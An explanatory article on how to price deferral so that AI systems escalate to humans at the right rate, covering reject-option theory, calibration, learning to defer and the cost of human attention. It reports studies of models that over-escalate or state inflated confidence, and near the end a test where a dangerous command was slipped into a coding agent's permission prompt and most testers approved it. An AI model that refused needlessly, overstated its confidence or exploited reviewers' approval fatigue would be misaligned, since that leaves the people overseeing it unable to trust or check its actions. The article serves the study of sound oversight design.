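# How to price deferral so that AI systems ask for human help neither too often nor too rarely

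## What deferral is and where its price is charged

Deferral means declining to decide a case oneself. For instance, an AI system that settles pet insurance claims may compare the vet's invoice with the policy and pay, or it may pass the claim to a clerk. Suppose that 1,000 claims arrive in a day, and that the system would get 820 of them right if it settled them all. If it passes on 950, it over-defers, because the clerks read nearly as many claims as before and the system saves them little work. If it passes on only ten, it under-defers, and about 175 wrong decisions go through. How often the system defers depends partly on the penalty people have attached to deferring, whether in a reward, a test score, an instruction or a decision rule. That penalty is the price of deferral, and people sometimes set it without noticing.

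Insurers already run systems of this kind. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes one in the German pet business, where software extracts the details from uploaded invoices, checks them against the policy and routes uncertain cases to human experts. Fully automated processing accounted for 49.7% of claims in 2025. To judge whether the system sends too many or too few claims to humans, we would also need to know how many of the automated claims came out wrong and how many of the others the software would have got right.

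### The terms

*Abstention* is deferral that gives no answer, as when the claims system returns only "I don't know whether the policy covers this treatment." *Escalation* is deferral that passes the case or a question to a person, as when the claim goes to the clerk's queue. Usage varies between papers. *GLiDE* (Allahyar, White and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the company Fastino Labs that assigns probabilities to a list of options. It uses "deferral" only for a rule that an application imposes after the model has answered, and "abstention" for an "I don't know" that the model has learned to choose, though both are deferral in the wider sense.

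The *threshold* is the probability of being right above which the system acts and below which it defers. With a threshold of 90%, it pays a claim if it is 93% confident that paying is right, and refers the claim to a human if it is 85% confident. *Calibration* is how closely the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right at that confidence. Of a hundred claims rated at 90%, a well-calibrated system gets about ninety right. *Overconfidence* is confidence that exceeds how often the system is right, as when it gets only seventy of those hundred claims right.

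*Coverage* is the share of cases that the system decides itself. If it settles 600 of the day's 1,000 claims, coverage is 60%. *Selective accuracy* is its accuracy on those cases only, so if it gets 570 of the 600 right, selective accuracy is 95%. A system with low coverage can still be useful. Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes AI agents that process Australian claims for spoiled food. They check for fraud, work out the payout and write a summary, and then a person makes every payment decision. Coverage of the final decision is zero, but processing time still fell from several days to one day or less.

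### From rejected characters to agents

The idea of charging for a non-answer is almost seventy years old. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, designed a machine for reading worn or badly printed characters, with one channel for each character and another for rejection. It minimized expected loss, using weights set in advance for the consequences of each decision. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, derived a general relation between the error rate and the rejection rate. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, state the modern form of the rule, which is to find the answer with the lowest expected loss and withhold it if that loss exceeds the cost of rejecting. If the best answer to a claim has a 10% chance of a €200 mistake, its expected loss is €20, so the claim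 should go to a clerk only if the clerk's time costs less than €20.

Setting the cost is the awkward part. Errors and rejections may come in different physical units, as Franc and colleagues note, and Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, doubted that anyone could sensibly price an autopilot's decision to hand back the wheel. Their alternative lets the user name a tolerable error rate, and a search over labelled examples finds the threshold that meets it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, they could guarantee an error of 2% with 99.9% probability while still answering almost 60% of the test images. (An answer counted as right if the true label was among the network's five best guesses.)

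One can also cap the number of deferrals, which makes sense when the bottleneck is how fast people can process the cases, as *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) argues. But Franc and colleagues proved that a fixed price, a limit on errors and a limit on deferrals all lead to the same kind of optimal strategy, which is to defer when the expected loss exceeds a cut-off. So an insurer that allows its system 300 escalations a day has implicitly set a price, and that price changes with the mix of claims. In a week of unusually difficult invoices, the price rises, and the system has to settle claims that it would otherwise have passed on.

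Chow's theory attached a cost to rejection but ignored who would handle the rejected character. In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) accounted for that person, who is good at some cases and bad at others, and called the approach learning to defer. If a doctor is even worse than the model at recognizing a melanoma without pigment, the model should decide even when its prediction is uncertain. A constant price for deferral is the special case in which the person's expected loss is the same for every input. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, introduced a training method that needs only samples of the expert's decisions. Language-model agents have since made the choice routine. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) observe in *Act or Escalate?* that an agent makes it every time it calls a tool or commits a change instead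 of asking for guidance.

### Four places to charge

The price of deferral can be set in the training reward, the test scoring, the instruction to the model, or an external rule based on the model's confidence.

One place to set the price of deferral is the reward used in training. A simple scheme gives the model 1 point for a right answer and 0 for deferring, and deducts an error penalty of λ points for a wrong answer. The price of deferral is implicit in this scheme, because the model gives up the point it might have earned on each claim it sends to the clerk. Lowering λ makes that loss weigh more against the risk of an error. Madras and colleagues made the price explicit, as a constant penalty each time the model defers, though they studied classifiers, not language models. Either way, training builds the price into the model's weights, so an insurer whose clerks become busier cannot adjust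 it without retraining, unless the original training varied the price and gave the model the current figure.

Test scoring uses the same arithmetic, but a test doesn't change a model's weights by itself. It influences the people who choose and tune models by their scores. Suppose the claims system settles 600 claims and defers on 400, of which it would have got 250 right. Under plain accuracy, a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or an "I don't know" earns nothing, so settling the 400 would add 250 points, and a guess can never score worse than deferring. If each error instead loses two points, settling the same 400 would lose 50 points (250 minus twice 150). A developer who trains a model toward plain accuracy is likewise giving deferral no more reward than a wrong answer.

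The instruction is the easiest place to make a change. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju put this sentence before the request for a decision: "Implementing a wrong answer costs 4× more than escalating." An insurer could write a different figure for each kind of claim and revise it every morning. But the model faces no penalty for ignoring the sentence. To use the figure, it has to estimate its chance of being right, compare that estimate with the break-even point (75% at this ratio) and act on the result, and it may fail at any of those steps.

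A rule outside the model asks less of it. The model supplies an answer and a confidence, and ordinary software applies the threshold. Allahyar and colleagues report what such a rule would do to their own model, on a sample of questions from a public benchmark:

| Confidence needed to act | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 81.5% |
| 0.5 | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| 0.8 | 67.9% | 95.0% |
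| 0.9 | 56.0% | 97.4% |

The operator can move between these rows without retraining the model. The rule can also escalate a case when the model has escalation among its own options but prefers another. In an example from the same paper, a customer reports a damaged parcel, and the model gives "refund" a probability of 0.64, "replace" 0.21, "escalate" 0.11 and "ask for more information" 0.04. The customer would get a refund if the system took the most probable option, but a rule that requires a probability of 0.8 sends the case to a person.

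A deferral rule can use monetary costs directly. For content moderation, *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) weighs the cost of a missed error against the cost of human review, calculated as reviewing time multiplied by hourly pay. It trains a second model to score how much to trust the moderation model, and chooses the deferral threshold using held-out cases.

How good the confidence scores need to be depends on how the operator sets the threshold. If the operator tunes it on past cases with known answers, the scores only need to rank the cases correctly, as Geifman and El-Yaniv point out for the raw outputs of neural networks. If the operator computes it from costs, answers given 90% confidence have to be right 90% of the time. A model that is calibrated on one kind of case may not be on another. Allahyar and colleagues' model has an average calibration error of 2.0%, but 7.5% on knowledge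 questions.

A model can also be confident about a doubtful claim. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases, where the available information does not settle the answer, from novel ones, which lie too far from anything in the training data. A system trained on cats and dogs might confidently misclassify a parrot. A separate filter that compares each claim with the training data can catch novel cases before they reach the model, but it can't use the model's uncertainty.

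An insurer can charge for deferral in several places at once. If the same threshold is repeated on noisy confidence estimates, each check stops some claims that another would have let through, so coverage is lower than with any single check. Repetition would be harmless if the estimates were perfect, because every check would stop the same claims.

### Belief and threshold

The system that passes on ten claims in a thousand may be overconfident, rating nearly every claim at 95% when it is right on 82%. Or its estimates may be sound and its threshold low, so that it settles claims it rates at 60% and is right on 60% of them. The clerk's queue looks the same in both cases. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show why with some algebra. If p is the true probability of being right, μ a constant bias in the system's estimate, and τ its threshold, the system defers when p + μ < τ, or p < τ − μ. A system that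 requires 90% and overstates its chances by 15 points therefore settles the same claims as an unbiased system with a threshold of 75%.

However, overconfidence calls for better estimates, while a low threshold calls for a different penalty on deferral. If a penalty only lowers the threshold, the system's confidence reports stay as accurate as they were, and an outside rule can still use them. If it also inflates the system's confidence, every rule that uses those reports will let more errors through. The deferral rate can't be used to tell which of the two has happened.

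DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured belief and threshold separately in eight language models. The cases came from records of human decisions, such as whether hotel guests kept their bookings and whether a lender approved a loan. Each case included a hint with a stated accuracy, for example that the lender approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, saw it again, and chose to act on it or escalate. The researchers fitted a curve to these choices and took the accuracy at which it crosses 50% escalation as the model's implicit threshold. They then removed the hint, measured the new escalation rate, and used the curve to find the matching accuracy, which is the accuracy the model acts as if it had.

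Two of the models show how far a model's estimate of its own accuracy can be from the threshold it must reach before it acts. Mixtral 8x7B acted as if it were right 97% of the time, when average accuracy across the eight models ran from 75% to 80%, yet it escalated so readily that its fitted line stayed above one half at every possible accuracy. GPT-5-mini had an average self-estimate of 80% against a real 78%, and a threshold of 53%, so it acted on odds barely better than a coin toss. Its average self-estimate was close to its real accuracy because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. They ranged from 38 points too low on one set of loan cases to 27 points too high on one set of online comments. Across all models and conditions, 66% of the self-estimates were too high.

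The method infers belief from behavior. It assumes that a model treats an accuracy printed in the prompt like its own estimate, which may not hold, and newer models may well have different profiles. The practical difference between the two models is still clear. Lowering Mixtral's threshold to reduce the clerks' workload would expose overconfidence that the model's caution had been hiding. Correcting GPT-5-mini's average confidence would change very little, because that average was nearly right and the problem was that the model needed too little confidence before acting.

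## Calculating the break-even price

A system should act when acting is worth more, on average, than deferring. Three numbers are enough to find the break-even point. Let r_c be the reward for acting and being correct, r_w the reward for acting and being wrong, and r_d the reward for deferring. (A cost is a negative reward.) If p is the probability that the system is right, acting is worth on average

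p × r_c + (1 − p) × r_w

while deferring is worth r_d. The system should act if the first amount is larger than the second. Subtracting r_w from both sides turns that condition into p × (r_c − r_w) > r_d − r_w. Since a right decision is worth more than a wrong one, r_c − r_w is positive, and dividing by it gives

p > (r_d − r_w) / (r_c − r_w)

The fraction on the right is the threshold. It measures how far the reward for deferring, r_d, is along the range from the reward for a wrong decision, r_w, to the reward for a right one, r_c. If r_d is three quarters of the way up, the system has to be 75% sure before it acts. Adding ten points to all three rewards, or doubling them, doesn't change the threshold, so schemes with quite different rewards can have the same one.

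### One formula in several notations

Chow's rule scores a correct answer 0, an error −1 and a rejection −c, so the threshold is (−c + 1)/(0 + 1), or 1 − c. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, state the rule for any number of possible answers: reject if even the most probable one has a probability of 1 − c or less. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compare the cost of a person's time with the cost of an error and get a threshold of 1 − (review cost / error cost), which is Chow's rule with c equal to that ratio. They also prove that, for a calibrated system, every other threshold has a higher expected cost.

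If a correct answer earns 1, an error earns −λ and deferring earns 0, the threshold is λ/(1 + λ). Penalties of 1, 4 and 9 give thresholds of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) works back from the threshold to the penalty for a model whose prompt states the required accuracy. A threshold of t requires a penalty of t/(1 − t), which is 9 at a threshold of 0.9 and 99 at 0.99.

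*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) avoids such large penalties by giving 1 − t for a correct answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15 and a mistake loses 0.85. These are the rewards of the previous scheme multiplied by 0.15, so an ideal decision-maker would behave identically under both, though a model in training may not. Changing the reward for deferral also moves the threshold. *TIAR* (2026) points out that a common training scheme, with +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, fixes the threshold at 0.5. If abstaining earned half a point, the threshold would be 0.75.

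The threshold is zero when r_d equals r_w, as it does under plain accuracy scoring. Hendrickx and colleagues therefore require the cost of rejection to lie strictly between the cost of a correct prediction and the cost of an error.

Deferral stops being worthwhile before its price reaches the cost of an error. *Learning with Rejection* (Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, 2016) notes that with two possible answers, there is no incentive to defer once deferring costs half as much as an error, because a coin toss does at least as well. With four possible answers, the best guess is right at least a quarter of the time, so the limit is three quarters of the cost of an error.

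A high threshold can also rule out acting altogether. Song, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents*, applied the λ/(1 + λ) rule to agents that answer questions by querying hospital records. Separate classifiers used an agent's queries and results to estimate whether the database contained an answer and whether the agent had found it. The system then withheld doubtful answers. With λ at 1, the share of GPT-4o's delivered answers that were correct rose from 54% to 69%, while coverage fell from 84% to 55%. With λ at 9, the agent rarely reached the required 0.9, so the system refused almost every question. This was the right result, because refusing every question scored +0.03 on average, while the agent on its own scored −3.02.

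The score was slightly above zero because about 3% of the questions had no answer in the database, and refusing one of those earned a full point. If ε is the chance that a question is unanswerable, deferring earns ε on average, so r_d = ε and the threshold rises to (λ + ε)/(1 + λ).

### The clerk's time and the clerk's mistakes

Suppose each claim the pet insurer's system decides wrongly costs €200 and a clerk's review costs €10. If the clerk never made a mistake, the threshold would be 1 − 10/200, or 0.95. When the system has a 0.95 probability of being right, the expected cost of an error is 5% of €200, or €10, the same as a review.

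Clerks also make mistakes that cost money. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) therefore counts the cost of deferral as the cost of the review plus the expected cost of the reviewer's errors. If the clerk gets 3% of claims wrong, deferral costs €10 + 0.03 × €200 = €16, and the threshold drops to 0.92.

When the clerk's errors cost the same as the system's, the threshold is the clerk's accuracy minus the ratio of review cost to error cost, here 0.97 − 0.05 = 0.92. The threshold is slightly below the clerk's accuracy because review takes the clerk's time. If errors were ten times as expensive, the threshold would rise to 0.965, and it would stay below 0.97 however expensive they became. A system that is right 98% of the time on some kind of claim should therefore never send that claim to a clerk who is right 97% of the time.

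If the insurer finds the queue too long and deducts a further €20 from the system's score for every escalation, deferral appears to cost €36 and the threshold falls to 0.82. A different insurer might treat the clerks' time as free because their salaries are paid anyway. It would then count only the clerk's errors, at €6 per claim, and the threshold would be 0.97.

| What the insurer counts | Cost of deferring | Threshold | Equivalent λ |
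|---|---|---|---|
| Review only | €10 | 0.95 | 19 |
| Review and the clerk's errors | €16 | 0.92 | 11.5 |
| Review, errors and a €20 charge | €36 | 0.82 | 4.6 |
| The clerk's errors only | €6 | 0.97 | 32.3 |

The €20 charge has the same effect on the system's decisions as cutting the €200 error penalty by more than half. If the system has a 0.85 probability of deciding a claim correctly, acting on it has an expected cost of 0.15 × €200 = €30. Passing the claim to a human costs the insurer €16, but the system's score counts it as €36, so the system acts and the insurer is €14 worse off on average.

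That loss equals €200 times the distance between 0.85 and the correct threshold of 0.92. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, derive the same expression for the error-penalty scheme, where the loss from a wrong choice is (1 + λ) times the distance between confidence and threshold. The insurer loses only €2 by misjudging a claim at 0.91, close to the threshold, but loses €20, the full amount of the charge, by misjudging one at 0.82.

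Treating the clerk's time as free sends too many claims to the clerk. A claim at 0.95 goes to the clerk at a real cost of €16, when acting on it would have cost €10 in expected errors. The insurer can lose at most €10 per claim this way, which is the cost it left out. The €20 charge is a mistake unless it reflects a real cost. If each escalation holds up other claims and the delay costs €20, the charge should be included and 0.82 is the correct threshold.

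### Errors that cost different amounts

The calculation so far uses one price for all errors, which would be badly wrong in a case Yu and colleagues studied. Their model uses weather and river-flow data to predict whether the Columbia River will be warmer than 18°C, which can harm migrating salmon. In their main scenario, which they describe as illustrative, a review costs 1 unit, a false alarm 3 and a missed warm day 100.

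If the model predicts a safe day, the only possible error is a miss, so with a perfect reviewer it should defer once the risk of error exceeds 1/100. If it predicts a warm day, the only possible error is a false alarm, so it should defer once the risk exceeds 1/3. These limits correspond to confidence thresholds of 0.99 and 0.667, so a person should review every day on which the chance of warm water is between 1% and about 67%. A single confidence threshold can't produce that range, because it always gives a range centered on 50%.

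An insurer might estimate that wrongly refusing a claim costs €500, since the customer may leave, and that wrongly paying one costs €200. If a review costs €10 and the clerk never makes mistakes, the system should refuse a claim without review only if it is at least 98% sure that refusing is right, but it may pay one if it is at least 95% sure that paying is right. If the clerk does make mistakes, the insurer should also count the clerk's wrong refusals and wrong payments separately, because wrong refusals cost more.

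Deferral can also lower costs here without reducing errors. Yu and colleagues prove that sending a set of cases to a reviewer raises overall accuracy only if the reviewer is more accurate on those cases than the model. The river model was right on about 93% of the days it deferred. Most of those days were not especially hard, but the model deferred them because a miss was so expensive. Overall accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.3% with simulated reviewers who were right 90% of the time, and rose to 93.6% with reviewers who were right 95% of the time.

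A deferral rule works better when it accounts for the reviewers' accuracy. When reviewers were right only 70% of the time, a rule that used this figure deferred 37% of days instead of 44%, and the average daily cost fell from 1.99 to 1.56 units. But accuracy was still only 84%, well below the model's accuracy without review. Yu and colleagues recommend estimating reviewers' accuracy from audited decisions.

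### Learning where the clerk is reliable

A clerk's accuracy can vary by type of claim, so a threshold based on the average can be wrong. Suppose a clerk is right on 99% of claims for dogs and cats but only 85% of claims for reptiles. If one claim in seven is for a reptile, the average is the same 97% as before, but the correct thresholds are 0.94 for dogs and cats and 0.80 for reptiles. Under the common threshold of 0.92, a reptile claim that the system rates at 0.88 would go to the clerk, at an expected cost of €10 + 0.15 × €200 = €40. Acting on the system's answer would have an expected cost of €24.

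Learning to defer addresses this by estimating, for each case, how likely the model and the person each are to be right. If review time costs nothing, the best rule is to let whoever is more likely to be right decide. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026) give a version for any number of experts in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer*. The model decides if its most probable answer is at least as likely to be right as the best expert's, and otherwise it defers to that expert. To include the cost of time, *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) charges a fixed amount for asking the expert, which would be €10 for the insurer, and another amount if the expert is wrong, which would be €200.

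Cortes and colleagues show that training a model for accuracy and then putting a threshold on its score can fail when the model is too simple for the task. Their example is a predictor that takes one number and answers yes above a cut-off and no below it. Judged by its score, cases near the cut-off are doubtful and cases far from it are clear. If the doubtful cases are actually all those below some value, no band around the cut-off will pick them out. Cortes and colleagues therefore train a second function alongside the predictor to decide what to reject. In *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, Mao (2025) analyzes a two-stage version that keeps a finished predictor unchanged and trains only the deferral function, which would suit an insurer that buys its model from someone else.

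It is hard to train a model directly on the insurer's actual costs. The total is a sum of fixed amounts, one for each wrong decision and one for each review. A tiny change in the model's parameters usually changes no decision, so the total stays flat and then jumps when a decision changes. Gradient descent, the usual training method, makes many small adjustments in whichever direction reduces the loss, but here there is usually no such direction. Researchers therefore train on a *surrogate loss*, a smoother function used in place of the real cost.

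The model with the lowest surrogate loss might defer on the wrong cases. A surrogate is *consistent* if minimizing it also minimizes the real cost. Cortes and colleagues call a surrogate *calibrated* if the functions that minimize it make the same choice as the ideal rule on every case. This is different from calibrated confidence.

For two-answer problems, they also prove that the excess in real cost is at most the excess in their surrogate loss multiplied by 1/((1 − c)(1 − 2c)), where c is the cost of rejecting as a fraction of the cost of an error. This guarantee weakens as deferral gets more expensive. The factor is about 1.3 if rejecting costs 8% as much as an error, as in the claims example with a fallible clerk. It is 1.9 at 18%, the level with the €20 charge, and 18 at 45%.

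With more than two answers, a consistent surrogate was harder to find. Mozannar and Sontag's *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* solved the problem by treating "defer" as one more answer. During training, the model gets credit for the correct answer and, if the expert was right, for "defer" as well. At the optimum, the scores rank the answers and deferral correctly, but they don't equal each one's probability of being right, because all the scores have to add up to one. If the model's best answer has a 90% chance of being right and the clerk has a 97% chance, the scores are about 0.46 and 0.49. The claim correctly goes to the clerk, but the score of 0.46 is far below the model's actual 90% chance of being right.

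The problem gets worse with more experts. Adding a second clerk identical to the first doesn't change the right decision, but it shrinks the scores to 0.31 for the model and 0.33 for each clerk. Montreuil and colleagues show that more experts also distort training. If six of eight experts are right on a case, that case counts seven times as much as in ordinary training, and such cases tend to be easy. Their alternative gives the model one output for the answers and a separate one for each expert, which at the optimum recovers all the probabilities. Consistency alone guarantees only the right decisions, and only in the limit of perfect training on unlimited data.

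Charoenphakdee and colleagues go further and don't estimate the probabilities at all. If rejection costs 0.2, the system only has to determine whether the best answer has a probability above 0.8, not whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96. They train a set of classifiers, one for each possible answer, to determine this. The method helps when probabilities are hard to estimate, as they often are with neural networks. But an insurer can't use these classifiers once the cost of a review changes and the threshold moves to 0.9.

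### What biased confidence costs

These thresholds apply to the real probability of being right, but the system has only an estimate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that if the threshold is correct but the estimate is off by a constant amount, the expected cost rises with the size of that bias, whether the system is overconfident or underconfident. With 5 points of overconfidence, a system with a threshold of 0.92 acts on claims whose real probability is as low as 0.87. It estimates 0.94 for a claim with a real probability of 0.89, so it acts on the claim at an expected cost of €22, when passing it on would cost €16.

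As the bias grows, it affects claims further from the correct threshold, where the loss per claim is larger. Suppose 100 claims a day are spread evenly between 0.87 and 0.92. The average loss on them is €5, which comes to €500 a day. If the same spread continued, 10 points of overconfidence would affect 200 claims at an average loss of €10, or €2,000 a day. Doubling the bias therefore quadruples the loss, and a small bias does little harm.

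In the claims example, one point of overconfidence has the same effect on decisions as a €2 charge for escalating. Ten points would lower the effective threshold to 0.82, as the €20 charge did, and the two together would lower it to 0.72. Underconfidence works like a subsidy for escalating, so a system that understates its chances of being right by 5 points defers as if the clerk's time were free.

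A constant bias is easy to offset in theory. An insurer that knows its system is 5 points overconfident can set the threshold at 0.97 and get the decisions it wanted. A bias that differs between kinds of case is harder to offset. Fumera, Roli and Giacinto (2000), in *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*, showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposed a separate threshold for each class. Song and colleagues corrected the estimates instead. They replaced each raw score with the share of past answers with about the same score that had been right, then applied the threshold to the corrected figure.

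Estimates can also separate risky cases from safe ones well and still lead to expensive decisions. Yu and colleagues trained a second model to predict when the river model would be wrong. It ranked errors slightly better than the river model's own confidence did, scoring 0.889 against 0.869 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet using it cost 0.567 units a day, against 0.416 for Chow's rule applied to the plain confidence, and it sent 44% of days to review instead of 31%. When a miss costs 100 times as much as a review, a day predicted to be safe should go to review only if the risk is above 1%. The second model had learned from 1,195 days, about a hundred of them errors, which is very little data for telling a risk of 0.5% from one of 2%.

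### The price and the belief

The threshold in the formula depends only on the rewards, while the probability is estimated only from the evidence about the case. If the insurer starts charging €20 for each escalation, an ideal reasoner's threshold falls from 0.92 to 0.82, but its estimate for a claim rated at 0.85 stays the same because the charge adds no evidence about the claim. The reasoner would gain nothing by inflating that estimate, since a bias in either direction can only make its decisions worse under the prices it faces.

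However, a reward that depends only on decisions can't ensure this, because an overconfident system and one with a low threshold can make the same decisions and so get the same reward. To reward accurate estimates, the reward has to depend on the confidence the system reports. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) analyzes such a reward, which builds on the break-even rule. The system states its confidence, and its reward is the sum of what it would have earned by acting at every threshold below that figure. If the real probability is 0.85, each threshold below 0.85 adds an expected gain and each one above it would add an expected loss, so the system maximizes its expected reward by reporting 0.85.

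The designer can weight some thresholds more heavily than others without changing the best report, as long as every threshold has some weight. In theory, then, one can put a price on deferral and still get honest confidence reports. Wang and colleagues found that language models' stated confidence stayed flat as the penalty in the prompt rose, but a penalty in training could shift it, because training alters the same parameters that produce the estimate.

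## Counting the cost of human attention

The claims example has so far priced a review at €10, enough for a clerk who costs €40 an hour to spend 15 minutes reading and deciding the claim. But a request can also interrupt other work, delay the task, lengthen the wait for the requests behind it, and leave the person less careful with the next one. Most of these effects depend on how many requests the person already gets, so a price that is right on a quiet day can be far too low on a busy one.

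### Time, interruption and queues

People can answer some requests in seconds. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Those who had to approve or deny all 18 of its actions spent 142 seconds on them, or about eight seconds each, which costs about nine cents at €40 an hour. An engineer who has to work out why a coding agent is stuck needs much longer, but there is little data on how long. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), which simulates teams of people and agents, found no estimates and assumed that resolving an escalation takes about as long as building a feature.

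Recovering from an interruption can take longer than answering the question. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times of 10 to 15 minutes for developers interrupted while fixing a bug, and 30 to 60 minutes for work on architecture or security. A clerk who works through escalated claims all day loses hardly any time this way. People can also be distracted when an agent asks nothing. Participants in *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave* (2026) kept part of their attention on a running agent because it might finish, stall or ask for input at any moment.

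When claims queue for review, each escalation also delays other claims. Suppose a clerk can review four claims an hour on average, and x claims arrive per hour. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and variable review times, a claim takes 1/(4 − x) hours on average from arrival to decision. That is one hour if three claims arrive per hour and two and a half hours if 3.6 arrive. One additional claim delays the others by a total of x/(4 − x)² hours on average, which is 3 hours at the lower arrival rate and 22.5 at the higher one. If an hour's delay costs the insurer €1 per claim, the delay to other claims therefore costs it €3 or €22.50 per escalation. The €20 charge from the previous section would be about right at the higher arrival rate but nearly seven times too high at the lower one.

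### Several agents and one person

An agent can sometimes find the answer itself and leave the person free for other questions. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this choice for several agents that share one person. In its running example, each agent handles one purchase for a manager and lacks one requirement, such as the longest acceptable delivery time. In each period, an agent can either search old records for the requirement or do a unit of work that doesn't depend on it. It can also send the manager a question. The manager is available in only some periods and answers at most one question in each. If the agent finds the answer first, it withdraws the question. The model adds a penalty for every period a task stays unfinished, every search, every question sent (for the interruption) and every answer (for the manager's time).

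Each failed search makes the next one less promising. If r is the probability that the records contain the requirement, and f the chance that one search finds it if it is there, then after k failures the next search succeeds with probability

q(k) = r f (1 − f)^k / (1 − r + r (1 − f)^k)

With r at 0.6 and f at 0.5, the chance that the next search succeeds, q(k), falls from 30% to 21% after one failure and 14% after two. A successful search saves the cost of an answer and the expected wait for the manager. An agent that has asked and has nothing else to do should keep searching while the manager is away, as long as q(k) times that saving exceeds the cost of a search.

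One might expect an agent with other work to put off its question, since it has something useful to do. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that the opposite can be true. Suppose a period of delay, a question and an answer each cost 1, a search costs 0.1, and the manager is available half the time. The records contain the requirement with probability 0.5, and a single search settles whether they do. The expected costs are then:

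| First move | No other work | One unit of other work |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 3.10 | 3.60 |
| Ask | 3.30 | 3.55 |

An agent should search before asking its manager if it has nothing else to do, but ask at once if it has work left, because a search would delay that work and the manager can answer while the agent continues. For an agent with work left, asking at once is the better choice even though it raises the chance that the manager has to answer from 50% to 75%. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well it uses people's time.

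The manager also has to choose which question to answer first. Wang, Liu and Wang prove that no method of scoring each task separately, for example by its urgency and the agent's chance of finding the answer, always gives the best order. In their example, task A is urgent and its answer is probably in the records, task B is less urgent and its answer probably isn't, and task C certainly needs the manager. With only A and B waiting, the manager should answer A first (an expected cost of 6.10, against 6.14 for B first). When C is also waiting, the manager should start with B (7.36, against 7.65 for A first), because the agent will probably find A's answer in the meantime, which leaves the manager free for C.

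The exact solution becomes impractical with many tasks because the number of combinations grows exponentially. The paper's policy therefore finds exact solutions only for each task alone and each pair of tasks. For each pair, it calculates how much more the two tasks cost when they share a person than when each has its own. For example, if the manager is available half the time and two stalled tasks cost 4 and 1 per period of delay, the task that costs 1 goes second. It waits two extra periods on average, so sharing adds a cost of 2. The policy adds these extra costs to the costs of the single tasks to estimate the total cost after each possible move, then picks the move with the lowest estimate.

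On 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, the policy's cost was on average 0.07% above the optimum, and 1.87% above it at worst. It cost 18% less than a rule that always asks, most urgent task first, 29% less than one that searches once and then asks, and 31% less than asking in random order. These are weak baselines, and the policy saved only 1.1% compared with one that solved each task well but ignored the queue, so most of the gain came from choosing sensibly between searching and asking. The queue mattered more with more agents, and this saving grew to 12.1% with 48 tasks.

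The researchers also had language-model agents carry out procurement tasks, four at a time, with a scripted manager. When searching was expensive, pricing the queue saved 11.2% on average if the manager was available a quarter of the time, and nothing if the manager was always available. The 11.2% average comes from only ten sets of tasks, and results varied widely among them. In their model, the researchers assume that every answer is correct, that agents never act on a guess, and that the person answers the fiftieth question as well as the first.

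### What repeated requests do to review

People who supervise agents often approve actions without looking closely. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked with a coding agent that asked permission before acting. At some point in each session, a plainly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

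Anthropic was arguing for its own automated checker, which blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers had no code of their own to lose. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. But more than four out of five testers let the command through even early in a session, before much fatigue could set in, so reducing the number of prompts would not be enough to fix the problem. What people are asked to review may matter more, since Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes.

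Surveys suggest that developers with real projects behave similarly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts, especially under time pressure. Of the 290 reports analyzed in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), 80 involved automatic approval, which some users turned on to avoid hundreds of prompts per session.

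Medicine has longer records. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analyzed about 1.3 million reminders to 112 primary care clinicians, such as a notice that a patient was due a vaccine. Acceptance was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time. The study was observational, so it can't establish the cause, but it suggests that an insurer should first stop its system from asking the same thing twice.

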